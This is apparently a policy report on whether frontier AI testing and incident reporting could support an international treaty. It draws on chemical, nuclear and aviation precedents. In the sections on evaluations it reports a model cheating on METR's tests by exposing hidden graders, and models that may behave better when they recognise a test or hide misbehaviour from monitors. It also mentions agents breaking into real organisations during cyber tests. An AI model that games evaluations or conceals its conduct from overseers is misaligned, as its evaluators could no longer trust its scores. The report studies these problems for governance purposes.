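The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws, which American lawyers call pre-emption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already displace conflicting state laws.

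None of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can override a state law without a statute. Congress has been reluctant to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

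A federal law on frontier AI is possible. A Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in the summer of 2026. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill would require incident reporting, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

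The bill originally barred states from adding substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed a federal "floor" instead. If the federal law required an audit every two years, for example, the original clause would probably have blocked a state from requiring one every year, but a floor would allow it.

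Whether the federal government blocks state AI rules affects how much the United States can learn before it negotiates a treaty. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, defends the states as "laboratories of democracy" in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He objects to a proposed three-year block on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replies that companies need consistent rules across all 50 states. A single federal law would give the national government regulatory experience, but blocking state laws without passing one would leave the country with little experience to learn from.

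As of 2 December 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead with her bill without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Trump could still veto the bill if it passed.

### China regulates the service more than the model

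China's main rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, almost three years before the EU could fine a model developer. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must use lawful training data, protect personal information and keep out banned content, such as calls to overthrow the political system. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has processed hundreds of generative AI services this way.

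In a 2024 technical document, a Chinese standards committee asked providers to keep at least 2,000 questions for testing a service's answers. At least 90 per cent of the answers to a random sample of these questions have to be acceptable. Chinese officials therefore have several years of experience in checking AI systems before release, and few other governments have as much.

But most of that experience concerns content. The 2023 rules exclude models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the public, even though the American hacking incidents happened during testing. The rules also do not require developers to find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which officials published in 2024 and expanded in 2025, discusses these dangers but is only guidance. A treaty on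 frontier testing would require something different from what China's regulator has been enforcing.

### What have other governments enacted?

Schwab and colleagues examined twenty "AI middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer. Among them are the EU, France and Germany (counted separately from the EU), Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. France and Canada are borderline because they host Mistral and Cohere, which build general-purpose models estimated to use less computing power than California's threshold.

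Five researchers searched laws, official guidance and national strategies between 8 June and 30 July 2026, reading the original texts rather than summaries. They applied an eight-step test to each document. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if it addressed a risk specific to such models. Provisions on loss of control or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons counted automatically. A general AI law that mentioned chatbots only as background did not count. The researchers excluded military rules and companies' voluntary promises.

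They then looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

Sixteen of the twenty governments had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. Of the 101 qualifying documents, 42 defined the models they covered. Binding documents were the least likely to do so, and 15 of the 20 contained no definition. South Africa had no qualifying documents, having withdrawn a draft policy in April. Chile and Nigeria had only proposals.

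The gap between form and force was widest in evaluation. Of the 136 provisions on it in the study, six were in binding law. Four of those six required someone to carry out a check, and only two applied to the company that built the model. Those two are Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. Yet according to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer. Under Article 30, companies must make an effort to have certain high-impact AI certified in advance, so whether South Korea is an exception may depend on whether a duty to try counts as a duty to evaluate.

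South Korea's AI law is still the closest to the EU's. It has been in force since January 2026 and requires AI businesses to assess and manage risks. But the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so it is unclear how strictly the law will be enforced.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, but companies choose which models to submit, and the institute cannot order them to change anything. Eleven jurisdictions in the sample had a body that evaluates AI, and only the EU's could act on what it found. These governments are building some regulatory capacity because their staff are learning how to test models, but they are learning much less about how companies respond to orders.

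Japan had no binding rules in any of the four areas. Its 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires testing before use and again after a major update, but it affects only companies that sell to the state. One Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". If so, counting only binding laws makes Japan look less regulated than it is.

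The study records what the documents require, not whether anyone complies. It covers deliberately chosen jurisdictions, so its percentages do not describe the rest of the world. Its categories come partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores so well. But the pattern held when the main analysis was repeated without 12 documents that had qualified only because they defined generative AI. The study is probably right that many governments have written about frontier AI but very few have imposed requirements on its developers.

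### How many months of experience are there?

By early December 2026, binding duties on frontier developers had been in force for 16 months in the EU, 11 in California and ten in South Korea. The EU had had the power to enforce its duties for only four months. China had regulated public AI services for more than three years, focusing mostly on content.

The United States and China host the leading developers, but neither national government has experience enforcing a law aimed at frontier risks. California has some experience, but the federal government would negotiate the treaty. Before the treaties on ozone and bribery, the country asking for a treaty had already regulated its own companies, which gave them a reason to want their foreign rivals bound too. The EU is now the most experienced regulator of frontier AI, but most of the companies under its strictest rules are foreign.

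| Jurisdiction | Main duty or commitment | Who enforces it | Since when | Enforcement record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Document general-purpose models; test and manage those with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office | Duties August 2025, powers August 2026 | Information requests; no known fine or order |
| United States, federal | Voluntary controls and outside audits under the White House accord | Nobody | September 2026 | None |
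| California | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Attorney general | January 2026 | No known penalty |
| New York | Similar to California | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Illinois | Audits | State authorities | Audits from 2028 | None on audits |
| China | Assess and register public generative AI services, mainly for content | Cyberspace Administration of China | August 2023 | Hundreds of services registered; little on frontier risks |
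| South Korea | Assess and manage risks | Ministry of Science and ICT | January 2026 | Grace period for fines |
| United Kingdom | None; companies submit models for testing voluntarily | Nobody; the AI Security Institute only tests | Institute founded in 2023 | None |
| Japan | Guidance, and testing rules for government suppliers | Government buyers, through contracts | Supplier guideline 2026 | None under binding law |

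## Are frontier AI evaluations good enough to write into a treaty?

The EU is the only jurisdiction that clearly obliges frontier developers to test their models, and it has been able to enforce that duty only since August 2026. A treaty on testing would therefore commit most governments to something they do not yet require at home. It would also need tests that let countries trust each other's results. Chemical regulators faced this second problem in the 1970s and solved it with a binding agreement.

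### How chemical testing became binding

National laws came first. Japan passed a law on new chemicals in 1973, the United States did in 1976, and in 1979 the European Community agreed that companies must test new substances before selling them. A company that sold the same solvent in all three markets could face three sets of tests. Governments also had reason to doubt some results. In the mid-1970s American officials found that some laboratories had run safety studies carelessly or invented data, and in 1978 the Food and Drug Administration issued rules on how laboratories must work.

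The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) legally requires each member to accept safety data from other members if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice.

There are now more than 160 test guidelines, each detailed enough for laboratories anywhere to run the same test. In the one on acute toxicity in fish, for example, a laboratory keeps fish in several concentrations of a chemical for 96 hours and works out which concentration would kill half of them. The principles of good laboratory practice require the laboratory to write a plan before it starts, keep its raw data, and have the study checked by people who took no part in it.

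Two later agreements filled gaps in OECD members' 1981 promise to accept one another's data. In 1982 members agreed that enough information to assess a new chemical's hazards should be available before anyone sells it. In 1989 they agreed to inspect laboratories and audit studies. Guidance from the Government of Canada explains that members then did not have to accept data from countries that had not set up an authority to carry out these checks.

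The members promised to accept each other's data, but each draws its own conclusions from it. A government cannot demand that a fish study be repeated merely because it was done abroad, but it can still ban the chemical. The OECD cites a 2019 estimate that the system saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

These arrangements suggest six requirements for a binding rule on testing.

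| Requirement | How the chemicals system meets it |
|---|---|
| A defined property | The fish guideline measures the concentration that kills half the fish in 96 hours |
| A repeatable method | Test guidelines, which the OECD amends almost every year |
| A threshold | None in the OECD decision; each government decides what result is unacceptable |
| Independent testers with access | Companies may run their own tests, but national inspectors can visit the laboratory and audit the study |
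| Resistance to gaming | Raw data, retained samples and internal checks make fraud harder |
| Acceptance across borders | A binding duty to accept data that meet the standards |

The system works without an international threshold, so a treaty could require tests without specifying what must follow from the results. AI models are also harder to test than chemicals, partly because a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

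### One model, three measurements

METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, uses a measure rather like the one for fish. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model's chance of completing the task falls to half, and calls this the 50 per cent time horizon.

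In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade it. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The time-horizon estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

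| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a treaty imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below that threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

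Negotiators could choose one rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats. Counting those attempts as failures would give a model a lower score the more it cheated, even if it could have done the tasks honestly. A developer would then have less reason to stop its models from cheating. Excluding the attempts would remove the data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a powerful model.

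METR still said it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well have been sensible, but another government could not reproduce it by rerunning the test.

### How much depends on the software around the model?

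Evaluators test a model through a harness, the software that presents the task to the model, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the choice of harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026.

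With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7 per cent at best. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations, using features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. With that harness, Astra scored 99.9 per cent and cost less to run.

The gap held at all six settings ARC Prize tried for how much the model reasons before it acts. Scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the other.

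Both results are correct, but the standard harness is better for comparing companies, because they all face the same conditions. For a dangerous capability, a government would probably care more about the higher score, since a criminal would use whatever software worked best. But a method that always uses the best available software is hard to specify in a treaty. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), how much an older model gained from such changes.

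The two harnesses also confused people who write about AI professionally. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only the older model's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. A ministry could easily make this mistake with another government's test report that did not specify the harness.

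### Faulty tests and familiar questions

A test can also be wrong in ways that a repeat run will not reveal. SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark, or standard set of test questions, that measures how well models fix real software bugs, using automated checks to grade each fix. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of its problems, and rejected 68 per cent of them because the instructions were too vague, the checks were unfair or the problems had other faults. It kept 500 of the rest as a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified.

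In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of those 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them had checks that rejected correct solutions, so about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set, were still flawed after the first review. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a high score could partly reflect memory. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

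Unfair checks make a model look weaker than it is, while questions it has seen before make it look stronger. Keeping the questions secret helps with the second fault but makes the first harder for outsiders to find. The OECD can publish its fish test because publication does not change how a chemical affects fish.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI systems, examined this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, then trained two OpenAI models to consider a set of principles against such behaviour before acting.

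After the training, the rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduces covert actions and that a lack of it increases them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test, and it is hard to say how much would remain in ordinary use.

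METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. A treaty that rewarded low rates of bad behaviour in tests could therefore reward concealment.

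This difficulty mainly affects tests of what a model tends to do. A test of what a model can do can also be gamed, because the model may hold back or its developer may not try hard to get its best performance. But a model that completes a difficult task without cheating has shown that it can do it, so high scores for dangerous capabilities are better evidence than low ones.

### A stronger case: simulated cyberattacks

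Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range represents a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. In early 2026 the institute reported that when models were each limited to 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. In April a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

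These tests meet several of the requirements fairly well. They measure something a government cares about, and officials can see whether the model took over the network. Another institute with a copy of the range could run the same attack. A model is also unlikely to complete a long attack by memorising answers if nobody has published the solution.

But the ranges have no human defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms, so taking over a simulated company does not show that a model could break into a well-defended bank. Evaluators also have to keep the ranges isolated, because models have broken into real organisations during cyber tests.

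The token budget also affects the results. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of a ceiling. In a 2025 exercise with easier tasks and weaker models, doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens had made almost no difference. Fixing the budget in a treaty based on the 2025 result would have led to underestimates of later models' performance.

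### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold?

Today developers mostly judge their own models, using thresholds they wrote. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model to reach that level. Roughly, this means a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, but began releasing a more restricted version two days later.

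Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about a different danger, the creation of novel chemical or biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create such weapons.

Both thresholds describe what a model could do in the world, not a test score, so somebody has to weigh test results, expert opinion and other evidence to decide whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI's decision suggests that a company will sometimes declare a threshold crossed even when this limits what it can sell. But two companies could reach different decisions from similar evidence, and a foreign government would have no agreed procedure for challenging either decision.

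Outside testers can help if they get enough access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR much more than an ordinary customer gets: the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness and answers to a questionnaire. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. It also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

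*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) sets a demanding standard. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods and report what they find, able to run and repeat the tests themselves, and able to continue over time. METR had considerable freedom in how it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it relied on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI had a legal right that could have limited what METR published.

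In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Embedded evaluators could follow a model throughout training instead of seeing it only shortly before release, and could check the company's reports against its internal records. METR argues that traditional pre-release tests cannot show whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires "deep access to internal systems".

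Embedding evaluators in companies would not settle who makes the decision. An evaluator who believes a model has crossed a threshold still needs the right to tell a government, and someone needs the power to act. The company should not be able to end the arrangement because it dislikes a finding. The evaluator's nationality would also matter in a treaty, since China might not accept the word of an American evaluator inside an American company, and the United States might not let a Chinese official into that company.

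### Do different governments get the same results?

Government testers have tried running evaluations together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its new name and Britain became its coordinator at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

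The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the clearest evidence on whether different institutes' results agree. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, so access was not a problem. Two of their benchmarks were the same. One contained school maths problems, and the other contained reading questions, including some that the text did not answer.

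| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, per cent correct | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading, score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap in maths arose because the institutes set different limits on the length of answers and extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways. They found this by sharing their code and reading one another's records, and after they corrected for it their results were within two points. The gap in reading arose because the American team had spent extra time writing detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two had used basic instructions.

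It is encouraging that three governments could find and fix a fault within weeks. But this was about as easy as joint testing gets, because the maths questions had known answers, the model was public and no company stood to lose from the result.

The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise. The United States did not take part in the second or third exercise, although many of the leading developers are based there.

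The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, and the results were much messier. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. One examined whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents used simulated tools, such as a fake payment system. Two other AI models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people then checked the same records.

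The two judges often disagreed with the human reviewers, one in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent, depending on the language. When they disagreed, the judges were usually more lenient. One reason was that some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which the reviewers counted as a failure and the judges sometimes did not. The reviewers also disagreed among themselves, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

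The other set of tests covered cyberattacks, and the institutes found faults in their own tests. When they searched the failed runs on one benchmark, they found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 13 per cent of cases for one model and 40 per cent for the other. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open, which caused four of its ten attempts to fail. The models might have failed many of these tasks anyway, but the faults probably made them look somewhat less capable than they were.

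Adan and colleagues examined what each institute did in these three exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the models. Of the ten members, only Kenya and Canada have no documented run of a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the lead institute ran them. The reports may have left some work out, and Canada may have preferred other tasks. Still, a country in Kenya's position would have to take much of the evidence on trust.

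The network has also begun to write common methods. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its first guide to best practice, covers tests that software can grade automatically, such as multiple-choice questions. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, record their settings and check automated grades against human ones. It does not cover how to interpret the results, or how to test agents, safeguards, how models tend to behave or whether a model helps people do something harmful.

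This is a reasonable place to start, but a treaty on frontier risks would depend heavily on the tests that the guide omits. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members plan to pay particular attention to agents next. The OECD already had methods for many chemical tests when its members promised to accept one another's data, whereas the network has one voluntary guide for evaluators.

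### A duty to test and share results

Governments could promise that their frontier developers will test for certain dangers before release and share the results with the other parties. The parties would not have to agree on a threshold, and not every test would have to produce a single number, as long as the report explained how the evaluators got their results. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are more useful to a government than any one of them alone.

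The treaty could specify what a report must contain: the exact model version, the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts, how the evaluators handled cheating and how uncertain the result is. It could also require developers to keep the raw records for inspection, as chemical laboratories do. Network members already agree on some of this. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists clear objectives, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty among the points they accept.

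Evaluators have not settled how much to share. A full report on a biological test could help someone build a weapon, and a description of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but would withhold such details. Governments could exchange the sensitive parts in confidence, though rivals would find that difficult.

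It would be a mistake for an AI treaty to copy, at this stage, the OECD rule that members accept each other's chemicals data so that nobody has to repeat a test. The three institutes discovered the fault in their maths results by repeating the tests. A duty to accept foreign evaluations could spread errors and prevent anyone from finding them. A right to repeat another party's test would be more useful, at least until the methods are more settled.

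Under a weak version of this duty, a developer might choose easy tests, make little effort to draw out a model's abilities and report that it found nothing alarming. To prevent this, the treaty would need to name the dangers to test for and give outside evaluators enough access to check the results. With those provisions, existing methods seem good enough for a binding duty, particularly for cyberattacks. They are weaker at measuring a model's tendency to deceive, because a reassuring result may show only that the model recognised the test.

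### A duty to stop at a score

A promise to halt the training or release of any model that reaches a certain score is much more demanding. An error could let a dangerous model through or cost a company billions, so the parties would have to agree on the score, the method and who makes the final decision.

Even the cyber ranges cannot yet support a treaty threshold. Suppose a treaty banned the release of any model that can complete the 32-step attack at least half the time. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, but with so few attempts, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The test therefore could not establish whether the ban applied to the model.

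More attempts would narrow the interval. Thirty successes in 100 would put it at about 21 to 40 per cent, clearly below half. But the result would apply only to one harness and one token budget, and a larger budget might raise the same model's success rate above the limit. The parties would also have to replace the range whenever its design leaked or models became too good at it, and then agree which score on the new range was equivalent to the old limit.

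A fixed score in the treaty would also tempt developers to lower their models' scores without reducing the danger. For example, they could train a model to refuse anything that looks like the test, even if users could easily get around the refusal. Testing a version without safeguards would make this harder, but the treaty would need to guarantee access to that version.

Legal thresholds do not have to be perfect. The EU and California both use the amount of computing used in training to decide which developers have extra duties. This is only a rough guide to danger, but it is easier to define than a capability, and the model's behavior cannot distort it. If the threshold is slightly wrong, a company does some unnecessary testing or avoids some useful testing, whereas a mistaken ban would have much greater consequences.

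A test score could instead trigger a closer look. If a model completed the attack even once, its developer might have to tell the other parties, restrict access to the model's cyber capabilities and let outside evaluators investigate. After a false alarm, the developer would lose some time and money but not the whole product. A low score would not prove that a model was safe, so the developer would still have to monitor it after release.

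## Is AI incident reporting good enough to write into a treaty?

AI models can still surprise developers that test them carefully. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test. Governments could therefore also promise to report AI incidents to one another, which would not require them to agree on a test score. They have made similar promises about nuclear accidents and air crashes.

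### What did governments promise after Chernobyl?

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout and Sweden asked Moscow to explain it. Five months later, governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which entered into force on 27 October, 30 days after three states consented to be bound.

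The duty to warn applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border. The release must also be one that could be "of radiological safety significance for another state", as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency puts it. The duty covers private operators under a state's jurisdiction as well as the state's own facilities, according to Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs' *ITS No. 19 of 1991* (1991).

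The state must then "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA. Article 5 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) lists what to report: the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility, the known or assumed cause, and the character of the release. The list also includes the weather and any protective measures. A government only has to provide the data it has at that point, so it can't delay the first warning until it knows the cause. Each party also names a contact point to send and receive these messages.

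The convention has some large gaps. It sets no radiation level above which a release counts as significant, so the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it was. It does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although they may do so voluntarily under Article 3. It also gives no one the power to inspect a state that fails to report.

Few accidents have tested the convention, with mixed results. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan gave the IAEA regular information, but the agency's head publicly asked Japan to send it faster and flew to Tokyo. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no government reported an accident. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless,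 so a government could argue that it had no duty to report the release.

Negotiators could finish in five months partly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents in January 1985. Many states with nuclear plants had also licensed them for decades, and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 the United States had required operators to report serious events within an hour. The Soviet Union had experts and regulators too, so inexperience does not explain its silence in April 1986. Countries without nuclear power could also join easily. El Salvador and Malawi are parties, and they benefit mainly because other countries must warn them.

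### Who investigates an air crash?

Air accident rules go further because they also set out who investigates. The international standards on investigation are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation. The state where an aircraft crashes normally leads, and the states that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft may each send a representative. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* adds that a state with many citizens among the victims can send an expert, who may visit the scene and see the facts the lead state releases.

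The sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent future accidents. It does not assign blame or liability, though prosecutors and courts can still do that separately. The idea is that a pilot or manufacturer will tell investigators more if those investigators are not also deciding who is at fault.

The 2026 rules of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, require the authority investigating an accident to be independent of the state's aviation regulator (IFALPA, *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, 2026). The authority produces a preliminary report within 30 days and should produce a final one within 12 months. The state leading the investigation may keep the preliminary report confidential but must publish the final one. If the final report is late, the state must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

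Article 38 of the Chicago Convention lets a state depart from a standard it finds impracticable, but the state must immediately notify ICAO of how its practice differs, and ICAO tells the other states. For example, a small country with no independent investigators could declare that its aviation regulator examines crashes and still remain a party. Foreign airlines would then know what to expect.

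Annex 13 followed a long period of national practice. Britain appointed its first accident inspector in 1915, and a 1926 American law required the Department of Commerce to investigate civil crashes, but ICAO adopted the annex only in 1951. The annex hasn't solved the problem of states investigating themselves. When Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, Iran led the inquiry, and Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, rejected Iran's account as inadequate.

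### What counts as an AI incident?

Governments have not agreed on a single definition of an AI incident. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act's general definition lists harmful outcomes, such as a death or serious damage to property. It does not mention cyberattacks as such, but the voluntary Code of Practice does, and sets a deadline for reporting them.

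California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces, covers "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
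4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if the developer was running a test designed to produce the deception.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and adds that a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

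The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework sets out 29 criteria for describing an AI incident but does not require anyone to report one. It builds on an OECD definition of an incident that includes harm of any severity. The European Commission (2025) said in draft guidance that it would try to align with this framework. But as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes, the guidance covers high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and not the separate reporting duty for frontier models.

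| | EU Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | Serious harm to people, rights, infrastructure, property or the environment; the Code adds serious cyber breaches | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California | Harm of any severity |
| **Deadline** | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | None |
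| **Recipient** | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | None |
| **Confidentiality** | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Left to each government |

The deadlines also start at different moments. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering the incident. In New York, the 72 hours can begin earlier, when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that spends a month confirming an incident would be late in New York, but could argue in California that it had only just discovered it.

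Under the Code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyber breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It must update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

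The first report under the Code resembles a nuclear notice. It gives the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model and the company's response, and leaves the full analysis of causes for later. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. California asks for only four things: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not ask for the victim's name or country.

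### When one law applies and another doesn't

Suppose a model breaks into a company abroad during a test, copies some files and causes $2 million in damage, but nobody is hurt. Under the Code, the developer should report this as a serious cyber breach within five days. In California, the developer probably doesn't have to report it, because the damage is far below $1 billion, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

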